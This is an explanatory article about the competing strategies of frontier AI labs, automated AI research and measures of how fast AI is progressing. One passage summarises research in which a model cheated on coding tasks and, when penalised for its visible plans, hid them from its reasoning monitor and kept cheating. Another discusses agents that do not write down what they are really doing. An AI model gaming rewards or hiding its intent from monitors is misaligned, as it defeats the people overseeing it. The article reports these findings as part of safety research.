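# Competing research strategies of leading AI labs and their effect on the pace of AI development

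## The leading AI labs and how they came to compete

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Few companies do this, because the chips and electricity cost more than most firms can raise. At the end of 2026, the best-known Western labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and leading Chinese labs include Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Their main products are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text. These models can write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks such as programming with little supervision. The labs sell similar products and hire from the same pool of researchers. Several say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

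### The labs at the end of 2026

| Lab | Ownership | Main product | Newest flagship model, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private company under a nonprofit foundation; Microsoft is a large shareholder | ChatGPT | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Listed on the Nasdaq; founders and a trust keep control | Claude | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Gemini | Gemini 4 Carbon |
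| Meta | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Meta AI, the assistant in its social apps | Muse Wonder |
| xAI | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company | Grok | Grok 4.7 |
| Alibaba | Listed Chinese technology group | Qwen | Qwen4-Max |
| Moonshot AI | Chinese start-up with venture funding | Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund | DeepSeek chatbot and models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

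OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the financial interests of shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints its board, while a trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's founders keep just over half of the votes on most other matters.

xAI has changed its name twice in 2026. SpaceX bought it in February and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October, as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported, Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". The older name, xAI, will do for what follows.

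A flagship here is the most capable model a lab offers for general use. Anthropic also has Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but it restricts access, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for software developers, lists the vendors' release dates: 9 November for Fable 5.2, 10 November for Gemini 4 Carbon, 16 November for Qwen4-Max and 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google describes Carbon as its most powerful model in *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026).

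The other entries in the table are less certain because they rest mainly on the weekly rankings of Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives the rankings for 23 to 29 November. A model's presence there is good evidence that people were using it that week, but weaker evidence that its maker had nothing newer. The word "Flash" in the name of DeepSeek's entry also suggests a light and cheap model, so it may not be a flagship in the same sense as the American labs' models.

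The same rankings give a rough idea of how close the labs are. Arena turns its votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. In the general table, Carbon led with 1,527 points, and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, was tenth with 1,501. Under the usual Elo formula, a 26-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 54% of the time. The gaps are wider in web development, where Fable 5.2 led with 1,822 points. Its lead implies that it would win about 60% of comparisons with Qwen4-Max and about 74% of those with Grok 4.7. The votes reflect what users like, as IT之家 notes, and a model can please voters without being better at difficult work. Voters' taste may partly explain why no OpenAI model was in the general top ten.

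### From DeepMind to the stock market

DeepMind is the oldest of the Western labs that set out to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. According to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026), it started with $1.85 million from Peter Thiel's Founders Fund in exchange for a quarter of the company. It made its early reputation with a program that learned to play seven Atari games from scratch. The salaries and computers for this kind of research required a wealthy backer, and in 2014 Google bought the company for £400 million.

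Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman and a group of researchers as a nonprofit alternative to corporate AI research. They argued that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Funding soon became a problem. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, when DeepMind's total expenses were $442 million, and it had to rent processors from Google to train a system that played the video game Dota 2. Donors had pledged $1 billion but had given only $133 million by 2021. To raise more money, OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI came to depend on it for computers.

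Anthropic's founders, led by Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because they doubted it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU public radio's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They started the company in 2021 and finished training the first version of their model, Claude, in the summer of 2022. They delayed its release, partly to test it further and partly to avoid starting a dangerous race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, by some accounts hurrying because it feared a rival chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

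ChatGPT's success also led Google to reorganise its AI research. Google had two large AI research groups, DeepMind in London and Google Brain, which began inside the company. In April 2023 it merged them into Google DeepMind under Hassabis to speed up its work, which ended a long effort by DeepMind's leaders to win more independence from Google. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. Chinese companies were building language models over the same period, and DeepSeek's R1 model brought them to worldwide attention in January 2025.

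Control of the labs shifted again in 2026. In August Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Anthropic and xAI, which had depended on private investors, also gained public shareholders. SpaceX, xAI's owner, listed in June, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put at a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI has filed for a listing too, but Altman has said that it will not happen before 2027.

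### How a frontier model is made

Work on a new model begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a network with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, predicts the next token, and the software then changes the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. By repeating this over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people reason in writing.

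A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. These figures are illustrative, since the leading American labs generally keep the size of their models secret.

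Pretraining yields a model that continues text well but does not reliably do what a user wants. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. The model tries each problem many times, and a checker scores the attempts. The checker may be a program that tests whether some code runs correctly, a person, or another model with a list of grading rules. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and long tasks require more of it because an attempt may run for hours before it can be scored.

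Inference means running a trained model. By the same rule of thumb, it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The model in the example could therefore produce about 30 trillion tokens with the amount of computation used to pretrain it. A product with hundreds of millions of users can soon exceed that total. Labs also run models for their own researchers. Kavukcuoglu has said that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). This work adds to the demand for inference.

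Training models, running experiments and serving customers all draw on the same stock of compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab owns or rents. New data centres take a long time to build, so this stock stays roughly fixed for months at a time. A chip being used to answer customers' questions cannot also be used to train the next model or test a researcher's idea. These uses don't all need the same hardware. Pretraining works best on a single large cluster with fast connections between the chips, while inference can run on older machines in scattered places. But a lab that wins many new customers still needs chips to serve them, and it may take those chips from research, at least until the new revenue pays for more.

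### Two measures of pace

Measuring the pace of AI development requires comparing models from different years. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) works poorly for this because models score near zero when it is new and soon answer almost everything correctly.

The research institute Epoch AI deals with the problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the capabilities index from here on. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is then:

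score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. Old benchmarks stop being useful because, once C is far above D, the formula gives a score close to 1 and further gains in capability hardly change it.

Ten points on the index do not correspond to any particular amount of useful work, and a ten-point gain near the top of the scale may matter more or less than one lower down. Because the index is a single number, a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at running an office may score the same as one that is moderately good at both. If labs train with the benchmarks in mind, the index will also rise faster than the models' usefulness.

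A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built the measure mainly on software tasks. It times skilled people on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the human times get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

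A time horizon is easier to understand than an index point, but easier to misread. A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do any two hours of a professional's work, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have results that a program can check, whereas ordinary jobs involve colleagues, partly stated goals and knowledge built up over years. A 50% success rate would also be too low for many purposes, and the horizon at 80% is much shorter. The measure becomes unreliable for the most capable models, because they complete most of the longest tasks and leave too few failures to estimate the horizon precisely.

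Both measures are also difficult to use for studying rivalry because they usually place a model at its release date, when a lab may already have had it for months. For example, more than half a year passed between the end of Claude's first training and its launch. A chart by release date would count that delay as slower technical progress. Neither measure can identify the cause of a rise, and if competition makes labs release finished models sooner, the chart will show a burst of progress even though research has gone no faster.

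### Three kinds of competition

The term "AI race" can mean any of three things. One is competition for customers, which works much as it does in other industries. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below the model it replaced, and Google sold Carbon at half price until the end of November, according to TecAdmin's listed prices. A company can do well in this kind of competition with a cheaper or more convenient product, even if its models are not the most capable.

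Labs also compete to reach a capability first. In a Financial Times interview summarised by Business Standard, Kavukcuoglu said that being at the frontier is "priority zero" for Google. A lab may want to be first because the best model attracts customers and researchers, because it expects an early lead to grow once AI can do AI research, or because it trusts itself more than its rivals with a dangerous technology. None of these aims requires it to sell the model widely, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5.2 show that a lab can advance a capability while withholding it from most buyers. This kind of competition includes racing in the strict sense, which means developing faster than one otherwise would because a rival might arrive first.

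States also compete over AI, above all the United States and China, but by different means than labs do. Governments can restrict chip exports, fund research or set national targets, such as China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Labs sometimes cite this competition to justify their own speed, and it does affect them. Since 2025, for instance, Anthropic has refused to sell to companies under majority Chinese ownership. But competition between states cannot explain the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in the same city, or between Alibaba and Moonshot. The following sections cover how labs compete for customers and to reach a capability first, and include rivalry between states only where it changes what a lab does.

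## Labs that bet on larger language models and automated AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic have much the same research strategy. Both build larger and larger language models, train them by reinforcement learning on long tasks such as programming, and then use them to help build the next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar path. According to the essay, people wrote the code for the first Claude. They later copied snippets from chatbots, then let agents, which are models that can use tools and keep working through many steps, edit whole files. They now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The essay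 calls the last stage, in which agents could build and train models, "closing the loop", and gives its date only as "20XX?".

The bet on size goes back to research at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the compute used to train it grows, roughly:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

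"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that training with ten times the compute cut a language model's error by about 11%. This predictable progress gave the labs a reason to pay for bigger models, but each further 11% cut required ten times as much compute as the one before. Four of the paper's authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic.

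Labs can improve their models by researching better methods instead of buying ever more compute. Much of this research is programming, which suits reinforcement learning because a program can often check the result. A lab that trains a model to write and test software for customers is therefore also training an assistant for its own researchers.

### How the feedback loop works

The loop begins when a researcher thinks of an improvement, such as a better way to filter training data, and asks an AI agent to test it. The agent writes the code, starts one small training run with the change and one without it, monitors both for faults and compares the results. If the change helps, the lab includes it in the next large training run, along with many other changes. The resulting model is better at programming and analysis, so it can handle longer tasks in the next round of research. When AI systems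 do enough of this work to speed up their own development, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement.

The loop does not have to get faster and faster. Suppose that each new model multiplies the speed of research by s, and that the next model takes d times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas have gone. If the first model took 12 months, the model n generations later takes:

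months = 12 × (d / s)^n

If each model makes research 25% faster and its successor needs 10% more work, the development time falls from 12 months to just over six after five generations. If the successor needs 25% more work, every generation still takes 12 months, even though AI contributes more and more to the research.

Speeding up only part of the work also helps less than one might expect. If agents take over a share p of the time that a project needs, and do that part k times as fast, then:

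overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Agents that did half of the work ten times as fast would make the whole project 1.8 times as fast. Even if they did their half instantly, they could only double the project's speed, because people would still need the same time for the rest.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal it announced the previous autumn of having an automated research intern. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

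The definition does not require the intern to succeed often or to work alone. OpenAI published newer figures in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. So about two-thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed human help a month after the announcement, and even these tasks were shorter than the few days of work in OpenAI's definition.

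The increase may also overstate how much the agents improved. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures below come from Infobae's article and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

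| Kind of work | Tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

The agents were best at monitoring and explaining, and worse at building the systems that research depends on. An agent that monitors a training run overnight saves a researcher time, but the slowest steps remain if people still have to build the environment and get the run started.

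OpenAI's researchers nevertheless rely on agents heavily. In October, each researcher's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. About two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at busy times. Infobae adds that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll was small and the respondents were judging their own company's product, but politeness is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

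### Anthropic and "closing the loop"

Anthropic tracks the same change with its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. They may overrate work by similar models and miss decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. Claude's share has probably risen a great deal, since a moderate error could not account for such a large increase, but the exact figure of 26% is less certain.

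The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic files IPO paperwork as company jockeys for AI dominance amid losses* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 90% of its code in September 2026, and that the volume of code per employee was 45 times that of late 2024. Agents write long programs easily, and a lab can discard much of what they produce, so this figure doesn't show a 45-fold increase in useful research.

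Those code figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. The cover of the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the newsletter writer and critic Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the filing in his own words, describing "closing the loop" as the core business plan and adding that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

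Anthropic's own statements are more guarded about full automation, though they suggest that it expects to gain a lot from automating research. The company does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting on the amended prospectus. Anthropic also warned investors that using AI in research may make its models advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report on the October filing.

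Anthropic also has a commercial reason to hurry. More than 80% of its revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It therefore needs a steady supply of new models, but it told investors that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors without similar constraints.

### Where the loop can stall

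Automated AI research still needs computing time. An agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the training run to test it can take hours or days, and many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. The final run takes even longer. Anthropic told investors that its runs may last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Adding agents does not make a run finish sooner, although they may notice earlier that it has gone wrong.

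The agents also use compute that experiments need. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest users about $23,000. OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. As iXBT reported, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers value a given percentage of their team's compute more than the same percentage of its people. If so, cheap artificial researchers would ease the shortage of people but worsen the more serious shortage of compute.

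Human judgement is another limit. Researchers call the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing "research taste". It matters most when compute is scarce, because each bad experiment takes the place of a better one. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers who worked on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

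The accounts are specific and suggest a contribution that the researchers had not reported two months earlier. However, they are a few anecdotes about one model, and people may be poor judges of where their ideas came from. One researcher told OpenAI that he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Anthropic has tried to measure taste directly with TASTE, a benchmark of judgement in AI safety research. Mowshowitz reported in November that when Anthropic removed a shortcut models could use to guess the answers, newer models scored lower than older ones, in some cases below chance. This was especially true of OpenAI's models. The decline could mean that models are getting worse at judging research, but Mowshowitz suggests that the "right" answers partly reflect Anthropic's research philosophy, which other labs do not share. Scores below chance fit his explanation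 quite well, since a model that knew nothing should score near chance.

Agents are also unreliable on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it has only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. Agents do catch some of their mistakes, which improves those odds, but TechRadar notes that work that looks finished may still contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. Some of OpenAI's researchers called part of the output "AI slop" that needed close review before they could use it at a larger scale. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running 16 agents at once, which gave each of them 16 streams of work to check. Beyond some number of agents, results would arrive faster than people could check them.

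### Different customers and different safety research

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for this research by selling to different customers. ChatGPT made OpenAI best known as a consumer company, while Anthropic concentrated early on businesses. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* gave this focus on businesses as the main reason for Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX. Individual users also matter to Anthropic, largely because they bring in employers. In its prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like using Claude on their own recommend it at work.

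Selling to businesses fits the automation strategy well. Software companies pay for agents that can finish long programming tasks, and an automated researcher needs the same skills. A consumer chatbot must give quick, pleasant answers to an enormous number of people, which requires a lot of inference and teaches a lab less about long projects. But the labs now differ only in degree, since OpenAI also sells Codex to programmers and Anthropic also offers Claude to individuals. The difference has not produced a clear gap between their best models. In November Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the capabilities index, and three points behind it on a similar index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

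These labs also differ in how they study the safety of their models. Anthropic has put particular emphasis on interpretability, the study of what the activity inside a network represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers trained a second, simpler network to break down the activity of a Claude model into millions of recurring patterns, or features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature influenced the model's behaviour rather than just accompanying it.

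OpenAI has done similar work on features, but much of its best-known recent safety research concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This worked well because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat. When they penalised the model for such thoughts, it learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and kept cheating.

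Both kinds of research would matter more in a lab where agents did most of the work. Reading an agent's reasoning takes little effort and no special tools, but it depends on the agent writing down what it is really doing. Interpretability could in principle catch an agent that doesn't, although the features found so far explain only part of what happens inside a model. OpenAI also hopes to use automated researchers for alignment work. Its staff's documented contributions to safety and alignment already rose by 77% between January and September, through new hires and existing employees changing their focus.

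### xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta also train large language models with reinforcement learning. xAI pushed the second stage unusually far in 2025. When it launched Grok 4 that July, it said that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, which had until then used most of the compute behind leading models. This was a bet that a model would learn more from practice on problems with checkable answers than from yet more text. xAI says its purpose is to understand the universe, and Musk presents Grok as a tool for science and engineering as well as a chatbot.

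Meta built its earlier reputation on Llama, a family of models with open weights, and replaced Llama with the Muse models in 2026. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He therefore accepted the basic idea of the feedback loop, but he disagreed with other labs about its purpose. In his view, they wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, while Meta would give people a personal assistant to pursue their own aims. This goal suits a company that already reaches billions of people through its social apps. Meta presents automated research as a means to a better consumer product, whereas OpenAI has made the automated researcher a goal with its own deadline.

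### Has research become faster?

The labs' evidence that their researchers are doing more is much better than their evidence that their models are improving faster. OpenAI's agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. But OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. Its researchers have the impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

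The capabilities index comes closer to measuring results. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, while Epoch AI puts the trend across all labs at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the comparison is loose because the two figures cover different models and periods, and OpenAI could have gained the extra points through more compute or better human ideas. Most of the growth in agent use came after May 2026, so an average that starts in August 2025 would also partly hide any recent acceleration it caused.

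Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research speed, even though Claude writes most of its code. Claude led 26% of the research in August. If that work accounted for 26% of the necessary time, and Claude did it instantly, the formula for partial automation gives a speedup of about 35%. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people must check what it does. A lab can therefore automate much of its work long before it doubles its speed, particularly if the remaining work includes the slowest training runs and the hardest decisions.

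Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. This would go further than OpenAI's target for March 2028, which keeps people in charge of the automated researcher. Clark based his forecast on the trend in AI capabilities, so it depends on that trend extending to the parts of research where agents are still weak.

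Anthropic gave a more immediate warning in November, when it amended its prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it "may imminently meet" its own safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations of future models, and had not found that any current model had crossed the threshold. The warning is weaker evidence than a measured acceleration would be, because a company selling shares has reasons to disclose a risk early, and some investors may find this risk attractive. But a measurement might come late. UA.News reports that Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had not always recognised significant accelerations promptly and might fail to do so again.

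## Labs that spread their bets or take another route

Google DeepMind trains large language models in much the same way as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has also kept up research into other kinds of AI. Some newer labs differ more. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs treats language models as a dead end, and Safe Superintelligence has put off selling anything to concentrate on research. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs also build large language models, but American export controls have pushed them to use fewer and weaker chips.

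### Google DeepMind's portfolio

Hassabis doubts that bigger models alone will lead to AGI. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he said that about half of the lab's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected to need both. A lab that studies several kinds of AI has more chances to find whatever language models lack. Google can afford this partly because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and so depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do. But TPUs are limited, and the other projects have to share them with Gemini and its customers.

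One of those projects is Genie, which turns a user's description of a scene into a place the user can move around in. It generates video frame by frame, changing the view as the user presses keys. When Google announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it called such models a "key stepping stone on the path to AGI", because AI agents could practise in an unlimited number of simulated places. Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and agents could do only a limited range of things in them. Project Genie, a prototype that Google opened to its highest-paying American subscribers in January 2026, stopped each world after 60 seconds, which is too short for an agent to practise a long task such as tidying a house.

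The scientific systems have done much better. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from measured structures and the sequences of related proteins, not from prose. In 2018 it won a contest to predict structures that laboratories had not yet published, giving the most accurate answer for 25 of 43 proteins. Two years later the contest's assessors considered its accuracy comparable with that of laboratory methods. DeepMind published more than 200 million predicted structures in 2022, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

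Other parts of the portfolio have moved closer to language models. AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, uses Gemini to propose changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. Google said AlphaEvolve had found a way to schedule work that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and a faster calculation that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The shift has gone further in mathematics. In 2024 DeepMind needed two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next year a version of Gemini, its general model, reached gold-medal standard while working in ordinary language.

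Google's varied research may also have helped Gemini, though the evidence is thin. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz collected early reactions to Gemini Neon, one of Google's newest models. One user thought it had an enormous advantage because it approached problems differently from other models, and another said it had solved problems that Claude Fable 5.2 could not. These are a few people's impressions, and different training data could produce the same effect without any contribution from the work on Genie or AlphaFold.

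### AMI Labs and models of the physical world

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris the following month. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he explained the move at a conference in July by arguing that large language models are a dead end. In September, he told students at Sciences Po that language models have very limited abilities and offer no viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026).

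AMI Labs builds world models instead. While a language model predicts the next token, a world model estimates what will happen next in some surroundings, given what an agent does:

next state ≈ f(current state, action)

A language model can write that a cup near the edge of a table will fall if pushed, because many people have written similar sentences. A world model should predict where the cup will be half a second after a push of a certain strength, and that a gentler push would leave it on the table. A robot could compare the two outcomes before moving. Eric Xing, whose institute in Abu Dhabi released a world model called PAN 2 in November, compares learning from text alone to learning to swim from theory, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

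Researchers disagree about what exactly the model should predict. Genie and PAN 2 produce video. LeCun's design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), does not. It uses an encoder, E, to turn each observation into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor, P, to guess the next representation. Training reduces the difference between the guess and the real one:

error = ‖P(E(now), action) − E(next)‖²

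JEPA leaves out the picture because most of its details are unpredictable and useless. A model that must draw every leaf on a windy day uses much of its capacity on leaves, whereas an encoder can learn to ignore them. But if E gave the same numbers for every scene, the error would be zero and its representations would hold no information, so training needs an extra rule to keep them informative. PAN 2 also predicts changes in an internal representation, but then reconstructs the video so that people can check the prediction against real events. Pascale Fung, AMI's chief research and innovation officer, argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over models that generate what they predict, according to *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, a report from a machine-learning conference by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网.

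The best experimental support comes from work at Meta before LeCun left. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a JEPA model on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given a photograph of the desired result, the model predicted the outcomes of many sequences of movements, chose the sequence whose outcome was closest to the photograph, made the first movement and planned again. In laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time, with extra photographs to show the intermediate steps. Planning each movement by predicting representations took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for an Nvidia model that generates video. These tasks are still very far from human-level intelligence.

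LeCun's broader argument compares the data that children and language models learn from. He often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. Yet the child understands objects, distance and cause in ways that a chatbot does not. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because what a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, while text contains the results of other people's thinking. LeCun replies that the repetition lets a learner find regularities.

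The dispute is over whether a system that learns mainly from text, perhaps with images and practice added, can acquire the abilities it lacks. Recent results make it hard to call language models very limited in general. Mowshowitz reported in November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since shortened the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But in mathematics, a computer can check the answer. LeCun's claim is more plausible for a household robot, which has to deal with objects that nobody has described to it.

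AMI Labs has yet to show that its approach can compete. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion in a seed round, a new company's first large sale of shares, from investors including Jeff Bezos's investment firm and Nvidia. It did not expect to have a product to sell for about five years. According to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, co-founder Michael Rabbat has said that the company is still researching and building, and he gave no product plan or timetable. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, is further along commercially. Its Marble model creates three-dimensional places that users can explore, with possible uses in games, visual effects and robotics.

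### Research before products

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. SSI says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (quoted in Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). A lab that sells nothing can "scale in peace", as SSI puts it, because it does not have to use chips to serve customers or rush out a model to match a rival.

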